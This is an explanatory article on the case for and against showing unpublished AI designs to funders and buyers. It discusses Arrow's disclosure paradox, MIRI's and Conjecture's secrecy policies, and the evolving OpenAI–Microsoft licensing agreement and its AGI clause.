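# Restrictions on sharing unpublished AI designs with donors, investors, acquirers and licensees

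## What an unpublished AI design is, and who asks to see it

An unpublished AI design is what a developer knows about how to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system but has not made public. It includes the system's architecture (how its parts fit together), training method, research code and experimental results. AI companies and research institutes hold a good deal of this work, and donors, investors, and prospective acquirers and licensees often ask to see it before they commit money. Some of them could use what they saw to build their own system with fewer safeguards than the developer would have used.

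Writers on AI security have several names for this knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some of these concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others concern further work on a model after its main training, such as teaching it to follow instructions, or ways to run the finished model faster and more cheaply. The definition excludes the trained model, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "algorithmic secrets". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses "research ideas" and lists them with model weights as the main sensitive information in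 AI.

### Four things a developer can share

The most limited access a developer can offer is use of a model. The model stays on the developer's computers, the customer sends it requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request or close the account. A developer who hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up that control. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that whoever holds the weights can run, alter and misuse the model without the developer's oversight. The holder also does not need to know how the developer made it.

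By contrast, someone who receives a design learns how to make a system but gets nothing to run. A developer can also share evidence of a system's behaviour, such as test scores, safety evaluations or a live demonstration. This evidence shows what the system does but reveals little about how to build one.

A model can reveal a little of its design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an outsider may be able to infer part of a model's architecture from published benchmark results, or from its outputs and how long it takes to produce them, and that the weights can show some of the methods used to create them. Outsiders quickly noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

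### What sets a design apart

Much of the difficulty of keeping a design secret comes from how small it can be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND describe insights that one person can pass to another in a few sentences of conversation. Experts at their workshop in May 2025 thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A complete custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize in a meeting. But the RAND team saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to take.

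A developer also cannot take back a design once a licensee's engineers have understood it. Engineers change jobs, and many may not recognise that something they know is a former employer's secret. The same applies to a technical adviser whom an investor brings to a meeting. By contrast, a contract can require a licensee to delete a model's weights when it has finished with them, although no contract can retrieve weights that have reached the public.

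A recipient can use a model's weights at once, but a training recipe is useful only to a recipient with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. At the frontier, few organisations have enough of all three. For those that do, a design can be worth more than any single model, because they can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every language model it built afterwards.

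They also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms were two years ahead of its rivals' would need about an eighth of their computing to match their performance.

The need for large computing resources therefore provides partial protection. Techniques applied after training can require little computing power, and a small team could use one on a model whose weights are already public. A recipient with no computing power can also give or sell a design to someone who has plenty.

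### Donors, investors, acquirers and licensees

Donors give money to a research institute or non-profit developer and expect no financial return. They need to know whether the work is promising, whether the applicants can do it, and what harm the result might make possible. They ask when they read the application and again when the grant comes up for renewal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to find descriptions of sensitive methods outside the developer's main defences, including in grant applications. A charitable foundation is unlikely to train a frontier model itself, but it may fund several groups in the same field or send the application to outside reviewers. An individual donor may own an AI business.

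An investor buys a share of the company and wants to know whether the technology works, how easily competitors could copy it and how much more money it will need. Fortune (2012) advised founders that investors can do without the details until due diligence, the close checking that comes before a deal. After the deal, larger investors usually have information rights, which are contractual rights to receive non-public information from the company. A standard inspection clause, found in 33 agreements according to Law Insider's *Common use of Inspection Clause in Contracts*, allows major investors to visit the premises, examine the books and question the officers. But it also lets the company withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret, which would normally include the design.

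Companies can refuse information rights to investors who compete with them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The model Investors' Rights Agreement from NVCA (2025), the US venture capital association, doesn't count a financial firm as a competitor if it holds less than 20% of any competitor and has no right to appoint a director there. A fund that owns 15% of a rival AI developer and can't appoint a director there could therefore keep its information rights in both companies. Large technology companies that invest in AI developers may see much more than the accounts. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, found that partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic can give cloud providers access to development methods they could use in rival models.

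Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list as a method of attack an investment or grant that looks innocent at first but that an adversary later uses as leverage to force access.

An acquirer wants the whole company, including its secrets. Before buying, it needs to find out whether the technology works, whether the seller owns it and whether the people who understand it will stay. If the purchase goes ahead, the company passes to a new owner, which lawyers call a change of control, and its secrets and licences can pass with it. If the purchase falls through, the would-be buyer still knows whatever it saw, and it may well work in the same field.

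A licensee pays for a contractual right to use someone else's technology. It doesn't need the design just to run a model, but to build on the method it needs the method in full, and it will keep asking for details as the method changes. The best-known licensee of this kind is Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods under the two companies' agreement of October 2025. Such a company may already have the engineers and computing power to use a design. Some large companies license a start-up's technology and hire its leading staff without buying the company, an arrangement known as a licence-and-hire deal. This gives them both the written design and the people who know the parts that were not written down.

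### Arrow's disclosure paradox

All of these parties want to know what they are paying for, but information is hard to inspect before purchase. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, known as the disclosure paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". By then the purchaser has acquired it without paying.

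Suppose a start-up has found a training method that cuts the computing needed for a large model by 40%, and can explain it in two pages. A bigger company is about to spend $100 million on a training run, so the method would save it $40 million. In the bigger company's experience, one in ten such claims holds up, so without seeing the two pages it should offer no more than about $4 million. The start-up knows its method works and refuses. It could prove this by showing the pages, but the bigger company's engineers could then use the method without paying for it.

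Arrow expected buyers to behave much like this one, judging an item of information by the average value of similar items. He saw that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept full property rights in the use of the information, but he doubted that any law could provide them. Similar ideas are hard to tell apart, using an idea in production tends to reveal it, and staff who change firms take ideas with them. Any buyer can also end the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost.

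Arrow worried that firms would invest too little in invention. He argued that information that already exists should go to everyone for the cost of transmitting it, and he did not discuss information that a buyer might use to do harm. A powerful AI design could be used that way. The start-up that shows its two pages may lose the sale, and it also loses its say in what the other company builds and how carefully. A donor that has no use for the method, by contrast, has no reason to take it without paying, but it is no better than any other outsider at valuing a method it has not seen.

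### NDAs, trade secrets, data rooms and clean teams

Owners usually ask a recipient to agree to a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before showing it an unpublished design. The recipient promises not to reveal what it sees, or to use it beyond a stated purpose. Trade secret law also protects valuable information, but only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide, lists code, model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the secrets that set AI companies apart from their competitors. An owner who shows these to people who haven't agreed to keep them secret may find it harder to claim trade secret protection later.

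Many venture investors nevertheless decline to sign nondisclosure agreements. Wilson Sonsini's *Should you require a signed NDA from a potential VC investor?*, which advises start-ups, gives several reasons. Venture firms read hundreds of business plans a year, and a promise to one company could keep them from investing in similar ones. Their partners sit on the boards of other companies, to which they may owe a duty to share what they know. Vetting each agreement takes time, and wealthy firms attract lawsuits. Many investors also say that founders need no contract because a firm that betrayed confidences would ruin its reputation.

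Morgan Lewis' *Should Venture Capital Firms Sign NDAs?*, a 2015 memorandum written for the investors' side, gives similar reasons but gives less weight to the reputation argument, which has weakened as the number of venture firms has grown. It also reports that some firms have begun to sign, partly to win deals and partly because older companies with detailed trade secrets may not talk without an NDA. Wilson Sonsini also makes an exception for a company built around highly proprietary technology that the investor has to understand. An AI start-up with a new training method fits that description, so it has better grounds than most for asking an investor to sign.

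Even a signed NDA may do little to protect a design. NDAs typically last two to five years, according to Fortune. Morgan Lewis advises venture firms to aim for a year or less and, if they have to accept a longer term, to consider a clause that lets them use whatever remains in their staff's "unaided memories". Staff can remember a method that fits in a few sentences, so such a clause gives away nearly all of it, but little of a set of accounts.

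Companies can also limit what a recipient sees and how many people see it. A data room is an online store of documents that a company opens to named people during due diligence. It can record who reads what and block downloads. Where the prospective buyer is a competitor, the two sides may appoint a clean team, a small, separate group that must read the secrets but reports only its conclusions to the buyer. For early talks, Wilson Sonsini recommends starting with material that is not sensitive and revealing more as trust grows.

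### Four positions and three questions

People take four main positions on sharing unpublished designs. Some would withhold them even from the people who pay for the work. Others would share them under contracts that limit what the recipient may do. A third group cares less about the contract and would show designs only to recipients whose goals they trust. A fourth objects to private access because it favours whoever has money, and would prefer wider disclosure. Much of the disagreement is about how much risk a design adds when the recipient already has the money, machines and engineers, whether restrictions hold after the recipient has seen it, and whether a funder or buyer can judge it without seeing it. People have less reason to withhold a design from a careful recipient if they believe that contracts hold, and less reason to show it to anybody if they believe that test results are enough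 to judge it.

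## The case for withholding designs even from funders

Some people would keep unpublished designs from everyone outside the project, including its funders. They argue that a dangerous AI system could hurt people who had no say in the deal, and that nobody can make a recipient forget a design, so a developer should turn down money that comes with a demand to see the work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the danger in a 2016 email. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, began keeping most of its results secret in 2018.

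### Sutskever's email of January 2016

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders praised open-source AI in interviews. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's main donors, that open-sourcing AI could make the world more dangerous, and linked to an essay called "Should AI Be Open?". Sutskever replied the same day, summarizing the essay's argument and giving his own view of it. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, another co-founder, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) gives the full text.

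The argument has three premises. AI may go through a "hard takeoff", improving so quickly that it far surpasses people before anyone can respond. A safe AI may be harder to build than an unsafe one. Someone unscrupulous may have access to an overwhelming amount of hardware. If a developer publishes everything under those conditions, that person can easily build an unsafe AI, which will then take off.

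The hard takeoff matters because in a slower one other people would have time to notice the unsafe system and restrain it. The difficulty of safety matters because it gives careless builders an advantage. If a developer needs two years to turn a design into a working system and spends one of them on safety, a recipient with the same hardware who skips that work will finish a year earlier. A recipient with more hardware may finish sooner still. Withholding the design achieves little, however, if the recipient already has it or would have found the same method within weeks.

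Sutskever gave no evidence for these premises and introduced the main ones with "if". His conclusion was also milder than the argument might suggest. He thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped OpenAI to recruit, but that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

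OpenAI (2024) responded to Musk's lawsuit by quoting the lines about becoming less open and Musk's reply to them. It argued that the exchange showed he had understood that its mission did not require it to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### When the funder has the hardware

Sutskever was writing to a donor about publication, but the danger he described depends on what a reader of the design owns and intends, so it is the same if that reader sees the design in a private meeting. Publication reaches far more people, but very few of them have the hardware to build a frontier system. A company rich enough to fund or buy a frontier developer may well have it. Even a scrupulous funder could pose this danger if it is in a hurry or too confident in its own engineers.

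A funder can also become a competitor. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk. In late 2017, when its leaders decided to create a for-profit company, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld funding during the negotiations. He left in February 2018, planning to build a competing AGI project inside Tesla. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to present him unfavourably, and it did not accuse him of taking a design. Still, the case shows why a developer might withhold designs even from a donor it trusts, since it cannot know what that donor will want in two years.

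### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In November 2018 its executive director announced that its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update*). This reversed the custom in computer science, where researchers post their papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings.

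The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a new programme based on ideas from three of its researchers. They were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network through many small adjustments. They wanted systems whose workings people could understand from the start. Soares described these aims in public but withheld the technical details. He said the team was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work.

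Soares's main reason for secrecy was that nobody could tell in advance which results would turn out to be dangerous. He thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. The bounds show how large an error could be, which makes calculations more reliable but no faster. The results might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can sort pictures of cats from other pictures, though it cannot do so itself. A theory of how to build safe AI might likewise help people build more powerful AI of any kind. Because it might take years to find out, Soares favoured delay, possibly for a very long time.

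He accepted that this worry mattered less if existing deep-learning methods were already close to AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence work on making AI systems more capable. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

Soares also argued that secrecy helped researchers think, because people who expected to publish held back from ideas that might have dangerous uses, often unintentionally. When MIRI held retreats at which everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, researchers reported that they thought more freely and discussed a wider range of ideas. They could pursue an idea before deciding whether it was safe to release. This evidence is self-reported, and Soares did not compare the results MIRI's researchers produced in open and closed settings.

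Another reason was that explaining half-finished work takes time and may help nobody. Soares pointed to Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations, and most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was still at the same stage as Faraday's notes.

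If outsiders can do nothing with the notes, showing them to a donor should be fairly safe, which is in slight tension with the fear of misuse. Soares could reply that somebody might later develop something dangerous from them, but that makes a leak of early research a smaller and more distant risk than a leak of a finished training method. The argument about free thinking applies to any outside reader, however harmless, because a researcher who knows that donors will read the notes may hold back much like one who expects to publish.

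### The exceptions, and what donors could still see

Soares did not intend to keep everything secret forever, because MIRI's findings would be useful only if they eventually reached the people building AI. The policy let MIRI decide later whether to share a particular result with the general public, other closed safety groups, or groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. He did not list donors among these groups, although the list gave only examples. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a result and the more likely they were to waste effort finding it themselves.

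He acknowledged that prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting if they could see less of it. MIRI would also have more trouble recruiting researchers and would get less outside advice. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018, money was less of a constraint.

Donors could not see what the new programme had found, but they knew roughly what MIRI was trying to do, how much it would spend and how many people it employed. In its appeal that winter, MIRI (2018) forecast spending of $4.8 million in 2019, up from about $3.5 million in 2018 and $2.1 million in 2017. It had reserves for about a year and a half, and had hired two of the ten new researchers it hoped to add over two years. It also pointed donors to recent public work from its older research programme, Agent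 Foundations, and mentioned two forthcoming papers.

The appeal opened a few days after Soares announced the policy. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, an average of about $2,700 each, according to MIRI's final count (2018). The total passed the first target of $500,000 but fell about $250,000 short of the second.

### How reviewers and donors responded

A reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors in December 2018 had trouble assessing MIRI under the new policy. The reviewer did not want to push researchers into revealing dangerous ideas to get funding, and thought an organisation like MIRI might really need secrecy. But MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and its researchers might instead have had nothing worth publishing, or have enjoyed believing that they had important secrets. An organisation might also use secrecy to hide misconduct. Donors who fund anyone claiming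 to have a valuable secret will attract frauds, but if they always refuse, they give researchers a reason to disclose things they shouldn't.

The reviewer suggested that large donors might read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. In the following year's comparison, the reviewer still found it hard to donate in good faith when MIRI disclosed so little, and noted that talented people have sometimes spent years in isolation on work that led nowhere.

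Some of MIRI's supporters thought the policy had changed less than this suggested. One had always endorsed donations because MIRI's general view of AI seemed sound, and had found most of its technical papers confusing. Few outsiders had checked those papers closely even when MIRI published freely, and some who did were unconvinced that the approach would work. MIRI had also taken almost six months to decide whether to release its work on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Because MIRI had been this cautious with a result it did have, its secrecy was less likely to be a cover for having nothing to show.

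A MIRI-funded researcher took a position between these two. The researcher thought donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but should not rule it out merely because it also did secret work. They could treat spending on secret work like administrative overhead, which brings no visible benefit, and ask whether the public work justified the whole budget. This gives donors a workable rule, though an organisation that published nothing would have no case for support under it.

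Logical induction also shows how much money a published result can bring a research group. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about four times what the 2018 appeal raised, largely because the work had impressed one of the foundation's reviewers. If MIRI had kept logical induction to itself, it would have needed another way to win the grant.

### What MIRI's record can show

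MIRI's 2018 appeal missed its second target, but nobody knows what it would have raised without the policy. A group of poker players matched some donations, which may have increased the total. MIRI also had years of published work, so donors who could not see the new research could still judge the people doing it. A new group would have no such record. MIRI's experience therefore suggests that an established charity can keep its results from donors and still raise money, at least for a time.

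The disadvantage to donors is clearer. They were funding a growing programme and had to rely on MIRI's own account of its progress. MIRI reported that progress in 2019 had been slower than it expected. Some supporters found this reassuring, because an organisation that wanted to mislead donors would probably have claimed success. The reviewer gave the report little weight, believing that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation usually is. Without seeing the research, donors had no good way to tell whether the problem was unusually hard, the approach was wrong or the team was weak, and each of those would call for a different decision about the next donation.

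It is even harder to tell whether the policy prevented any harm, because that depends on what MIRI withheld and what other developers would have done with it. Outsiders know neither, and MIRI's staff could only guess at the second. The public would have seen no disaster whether MIRI kept a dangerous result secret or never found one.

The slow progress in 2019 makes it somewhat more likely that there was little to protect, but does not show that the policy was a mistake. Soares argued that researchers cannot tell in advance which ideas will prove dangerous, so a cautious group will withhold many harmless ones. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences of such a step. Most of the data so far concern the policy's drawbacks.

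### Conjecture's infohazard policy

MIRI described its policy in general terms, but Conjecture, an AI safety company, published detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). An infohazard is information that can cause harm if it spreads, and Conjecture was concerned with information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. People at the company had run into difficulties with such information at EleutherAI, an open-source research community.

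The rules class each project as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people named on a written list, a private project with particular groups, such as another research organisation, and a public project with anyone. One senior person, the infohazard coordinator, knows about every secret and private project. Staff should start any new technical project as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. They may publish a private project only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job.

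Conjecture justified these rules with a calculation. If each person who knows a company's secrets independently has a 95% chance of keeping all of them, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. That chance is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

The same calculation applies to funders. If ten people know a design and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them do is about 60%. If an investor brings in five more people to examine it, the chance falls to about 46%. These percentages are only illustrative, because people who work together may be careful or careless together, and some leaks do no harm. But the calculation shows that a funder adds risk even if its staff are as trustworthy as the developer's own.

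Conjecture allowed a secret project's list to include people from other organisations, so in principle an investor's adviser could be on it. But each person had to need the information, existing members could object, and the coordinator had the final word. The rules went beyond designs and also barred staff from revealing that Conjecture was using, or was interested in using, a published technique to train networks faster, because that might draw attention to the technique. An investor who asked how the company trained its models might therefore have got no answer.

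Between organisations, the policy relied mostly on reputation. Conjecture reasoned that alignment was a small field, in which anyone who leaked an agreed secret would suffer for it permanently. That may deter researchers who need one another's trust, but it is a weaker restraint on a large investor or acquirer from outside the field, which does not depend on the good opinion of a few alignment groups. Conjecture also designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies. It was still testing them when it published them and planned to review them every quarter, so the document contains no evidence of how well they worked.

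Other developers have narrower rules. Anthropic has described weighing each release case by case and formally reviewing the difficult ones. Under that approach, a developer can quickly publish a safety result that wouldn't help anyone build a stronger system, and can show that work to its funders.

### Secrecy and the cost of frontier AI

MIRI could keep its results from donors partly because it was cheap to run. Its 2018 budget was about $3.5 million, and a few hundred individual donors could cover a useful share of that. A frontier developer needs far more money. OpenAI says its founders realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

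Few funders can provide that much, and some of them are large technology companies with their own hardware and engineers. Sutskever's summary applies most clearly to these companies, so the developers that most need their money also have the strongest reason to keep their designs secret. A developer could offer test results and demonstrations instead, but these may not satisfy a funder. If a careful developer then loses the money to a careless one, its secrecy may have made things worse.

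Supporters of withholding can answer that a careful developer gains little if it gets the money to stay ahead by giving its methods to a company that may use them carelessly. This answer is strong if the funder could not soon have discovered those methods itself, but much weaker if its own researchers were about to find them.

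## The case for sharing under contract, and the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

Others would show a design to a funder or buyer and rely on a contract to limit how the recipient uses it. They argue that frontier AI is expensive, and that a careful developer that cannot pay for computing power will have little influence on the most powerful systems, because somebody else will build them. The few companies able to pay want something in return, often the technology itself. A contract can give it to them while restricting what they use it for, how large a system they build with it, and how long they may use it. The developer then keeps some say over its design, which it would lose if it published the work, or if it ran out of money and its researchers joined a rival.

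OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the best-documented attempt to share unpublished AI designs under contract. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the two companies have rewritten the terms several times. Many of the details became public through Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

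### Why Microsoft wanted access

At first Microsoft helped OpenAI for publicity. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a donation of $50 million in computing over three years. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, including Microsoft's internal slides from that month. The slides list the expected benefits: a high-profile customer for Microsoft's Azure cloud computing service, a better reputation in AI and a new audience of developers.

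OpenAI's next request, in 2017, was far larger. It wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips to train a system to play Dota 2, a competitive video game. Microsoft's cloud executives decided the deal would cost too much, and OpenAI went to Google instead. Early the next year Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of chips.

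In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, this time in return for a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. Other things had changed too. Scott had become worried about Google's lead in training models, and he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had come to think that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. Still, the sequence fits the argument for sharing, because Microsoft had given a modest sum for publicity and refused a large one that would have brought it little else, but invested $1 billion once it could use the results.

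At the trial in May 2026, Nadella agreed under cross-examination that access to OpenAI's technology had been central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it gave up scarce machines that its own researchers could have used. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, in GeekWire's account of the same day, and he wanted Microsoft to have the resulting intellectual property (IP). In a 2022 email, he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to the early personal-computer business, in which IBM had been Microsoft's partner.

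A developer cannot easily satisfy an investor of this kind with test scores and demonstrations. These might show that the technology works, but Microsoft had given up part of its own research to pay for OpenAI's and needed to be able to continue the work if the partnership ended.

OpenAI's leaders believed they had few alternatives. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had left for Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale it needed to compete with Google. He thought that continuing to publish its research might make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI could not match DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft offered the money with the least compromise. Both messages appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk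 v. Altman* (2026).

Karpathy was arguing for a merger with Tesla, but his point about publication also supports a private licence. A developer that publishes its methods gives them to its richest rival for free, whereas one that licenses them to a single partner is paid, knows who has them and can attach conditions.

A partner may also need some of the design to do its own job. Microsoft built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models, and Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that some Microsoft engineers therefore had to know in detail how OpenAI's algorithms worked. A partner that owns a large share of the developer also has a reason to keep the design secret from everyone else. After the reorganisation of October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, and it would lose some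 of that if a competitor obtained the methods. The stake does not necessarily give Microsoft a reason to use the design cautiously.

Not all investors in frontier AI developers demand access to their designs. A group of investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to finance OpenAI in 2025 on condition that it finished changing its corporate structure by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had a popular product and large revenues, which it had lacked in 2019, so investors could value it without studying its methods. A young developer may have to share designs to get money that an established one could raise by selling shares. A technology company that competes in AI will probably ask for more access than a financial investor does.

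### 2019: a licence to "pre-AGI" technology

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it said it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later statements of the terms. According to The Information, Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided before then that the company had reached AGI. After such a decision, Microsoft would have no right to later models.

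Most licences run for a number of years or cover a list of products. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI also had a limit based on what the technology could do. The safety argument for this limit is that OpenAI would let a commercial partner use and sell its ordinary systems, while the board of a charity would keep control of any system powerful enough to endanger everyone.

The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit at the trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost the same as the definition in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI could use a broad phrase in the Charter because it was describing a goal. Under the contract, OpenAI and Microsoft might have to agree, with a great deal of money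 at stake, on whether a particular system outperformed people at *most* valuable work, and the definition includes no test for that.

A more serious weakness is that the limit applied to AGI itself and not to the knowledge that leads up to it. If a developer shares every training method until the day before it reaches AGI, its partner has nearly everything it needs to build AGI too, and may do so soon afterwards if it owns large data centres. The clause could stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's AGI, but it could do much less to stop Microsoft from building its own.

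The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. This suggests a reason for developers to negotiate early, since a partner will more readily accept a strict limit that it never expects to reach. But once the limit begins to matter, the partner has a strong reason to ask for a change, and by then the developer may depend on the partner's money.

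Although Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, the 2019 deal also gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (Waters, 2026) reports that Nadella told the jury the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to the technology but no operational control, a distinction that Musk's lawyers disputed. Microsoft could not use the veto to direct OpenAI's research, but OpenAI had to negotiate with Microsoft before it could reorganise in 2025, and Microsoft used those negotiations to improve its rights to the technology.

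In 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3, its language model at the time, exclusively to Microsoft. Altman told Musk that Microsoft had received a copy to use in its own products and that OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone else over the internet.

### 2023: a test based on profit, and Microsoft staff inside OpenAI

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and that year's agreement contained a new test for AGI. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. Neither company announced the test. Willison quotes it from a summary of a December 2024 report in The Information.

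Profits are easier to measure than the share of human work that a machine does better than people. Even so, the two companies could have disagreed about whether the test was met, because it concerned what the systems were able to earn, not what they had earned. Profit is also a poor guide to danger. A system that could break into almost any computer network might earn very little if its developer did not release it, while a harmless assistant with a billion subscribers might pass $100 billion in profits within a few years.

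The test also tied the end of Microsoft's access to the size of the investors' returns. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 put the company's own target at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025. After four increases it would be about $191 billion. If the threshold for AGI rose along with these entitlements, the figure OpenAI had to reach before it could withhold a model as AGI would also have grown every year.

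Luciano-Adams also reports that, according to Musk's lawyer, the 2023 terms already gave Microsoft rights to AGI. Piedmont Exedra dates those rights to 2025, and OpenAI's announcement that year described them as new, so the later date is more likely. The difference may have been small in practice, because AGI was already far off under the 2023 test.

The agreement also gave Microsoft the right to place 20 of its engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years. Accounts of what followed differ slightly. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft would later be entitled to one embedded employee for every ten OpenAI employees. According to Luciano-Adams, Nadella acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would come from Microsoft. Under the terms Piedmont Exedra describes, an OpenAI with 3,000 employees would have had to admit 300 people from Microsoft.

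The clause that lets Microsoft engineers work beside OpenAI's researchers may reveal more about unpublished designs than any other in the agreement. An engineer in that position learns which experiments failed, which settings matter and why the team chose one method over another. Much of that is never written down, and the engineer takes it back to Microsoft. Microsoft had good commercial reasons to want the clause, since it had to build the machines and sell the products, but limiting access to a short list of named engineers would have met many of those needs with less exposure.

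In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority over the company to dismiss Altman, relying partly on a report in which Sutskever accused him of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone else who left. Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, testified that this offer "changed the calculus" for the board. Altman returned within days.

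Before OpenAI announced Altman's return, Microsoft also gave its opinion on possible new directors. According to GeekWire's report of the trial, Nadella objected to a former head of Google's cloud business and a former director of Amazon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his view and that the board could have ignored it. Even so, the new directors would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and so whether Microsoft would lose access to future models. The contract gave Microsoft no vote on that decision, but its money and job offers gave it influence over who would make it, which weakens the AGI clause as a safeguard.

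### 2024: OpenAI's code and the o1 dispute

By 2024 Microsoft had hired Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and later the chatbot company Inflection, to run its consumer AI products. With that experience, he could make good use of OpenAI's secrets. In June 2024 people familiar with the matter told Semafor that he had been studying the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4, and that some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable about it.

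Microsoft's rights at that time covered products that OpenAI had launched, but not its most secret research. In practice, Microsoft often saw new products long before the public did, because the two companies worked closely to prepare them for the market and the engineers could not do that work if they waited for the launch.

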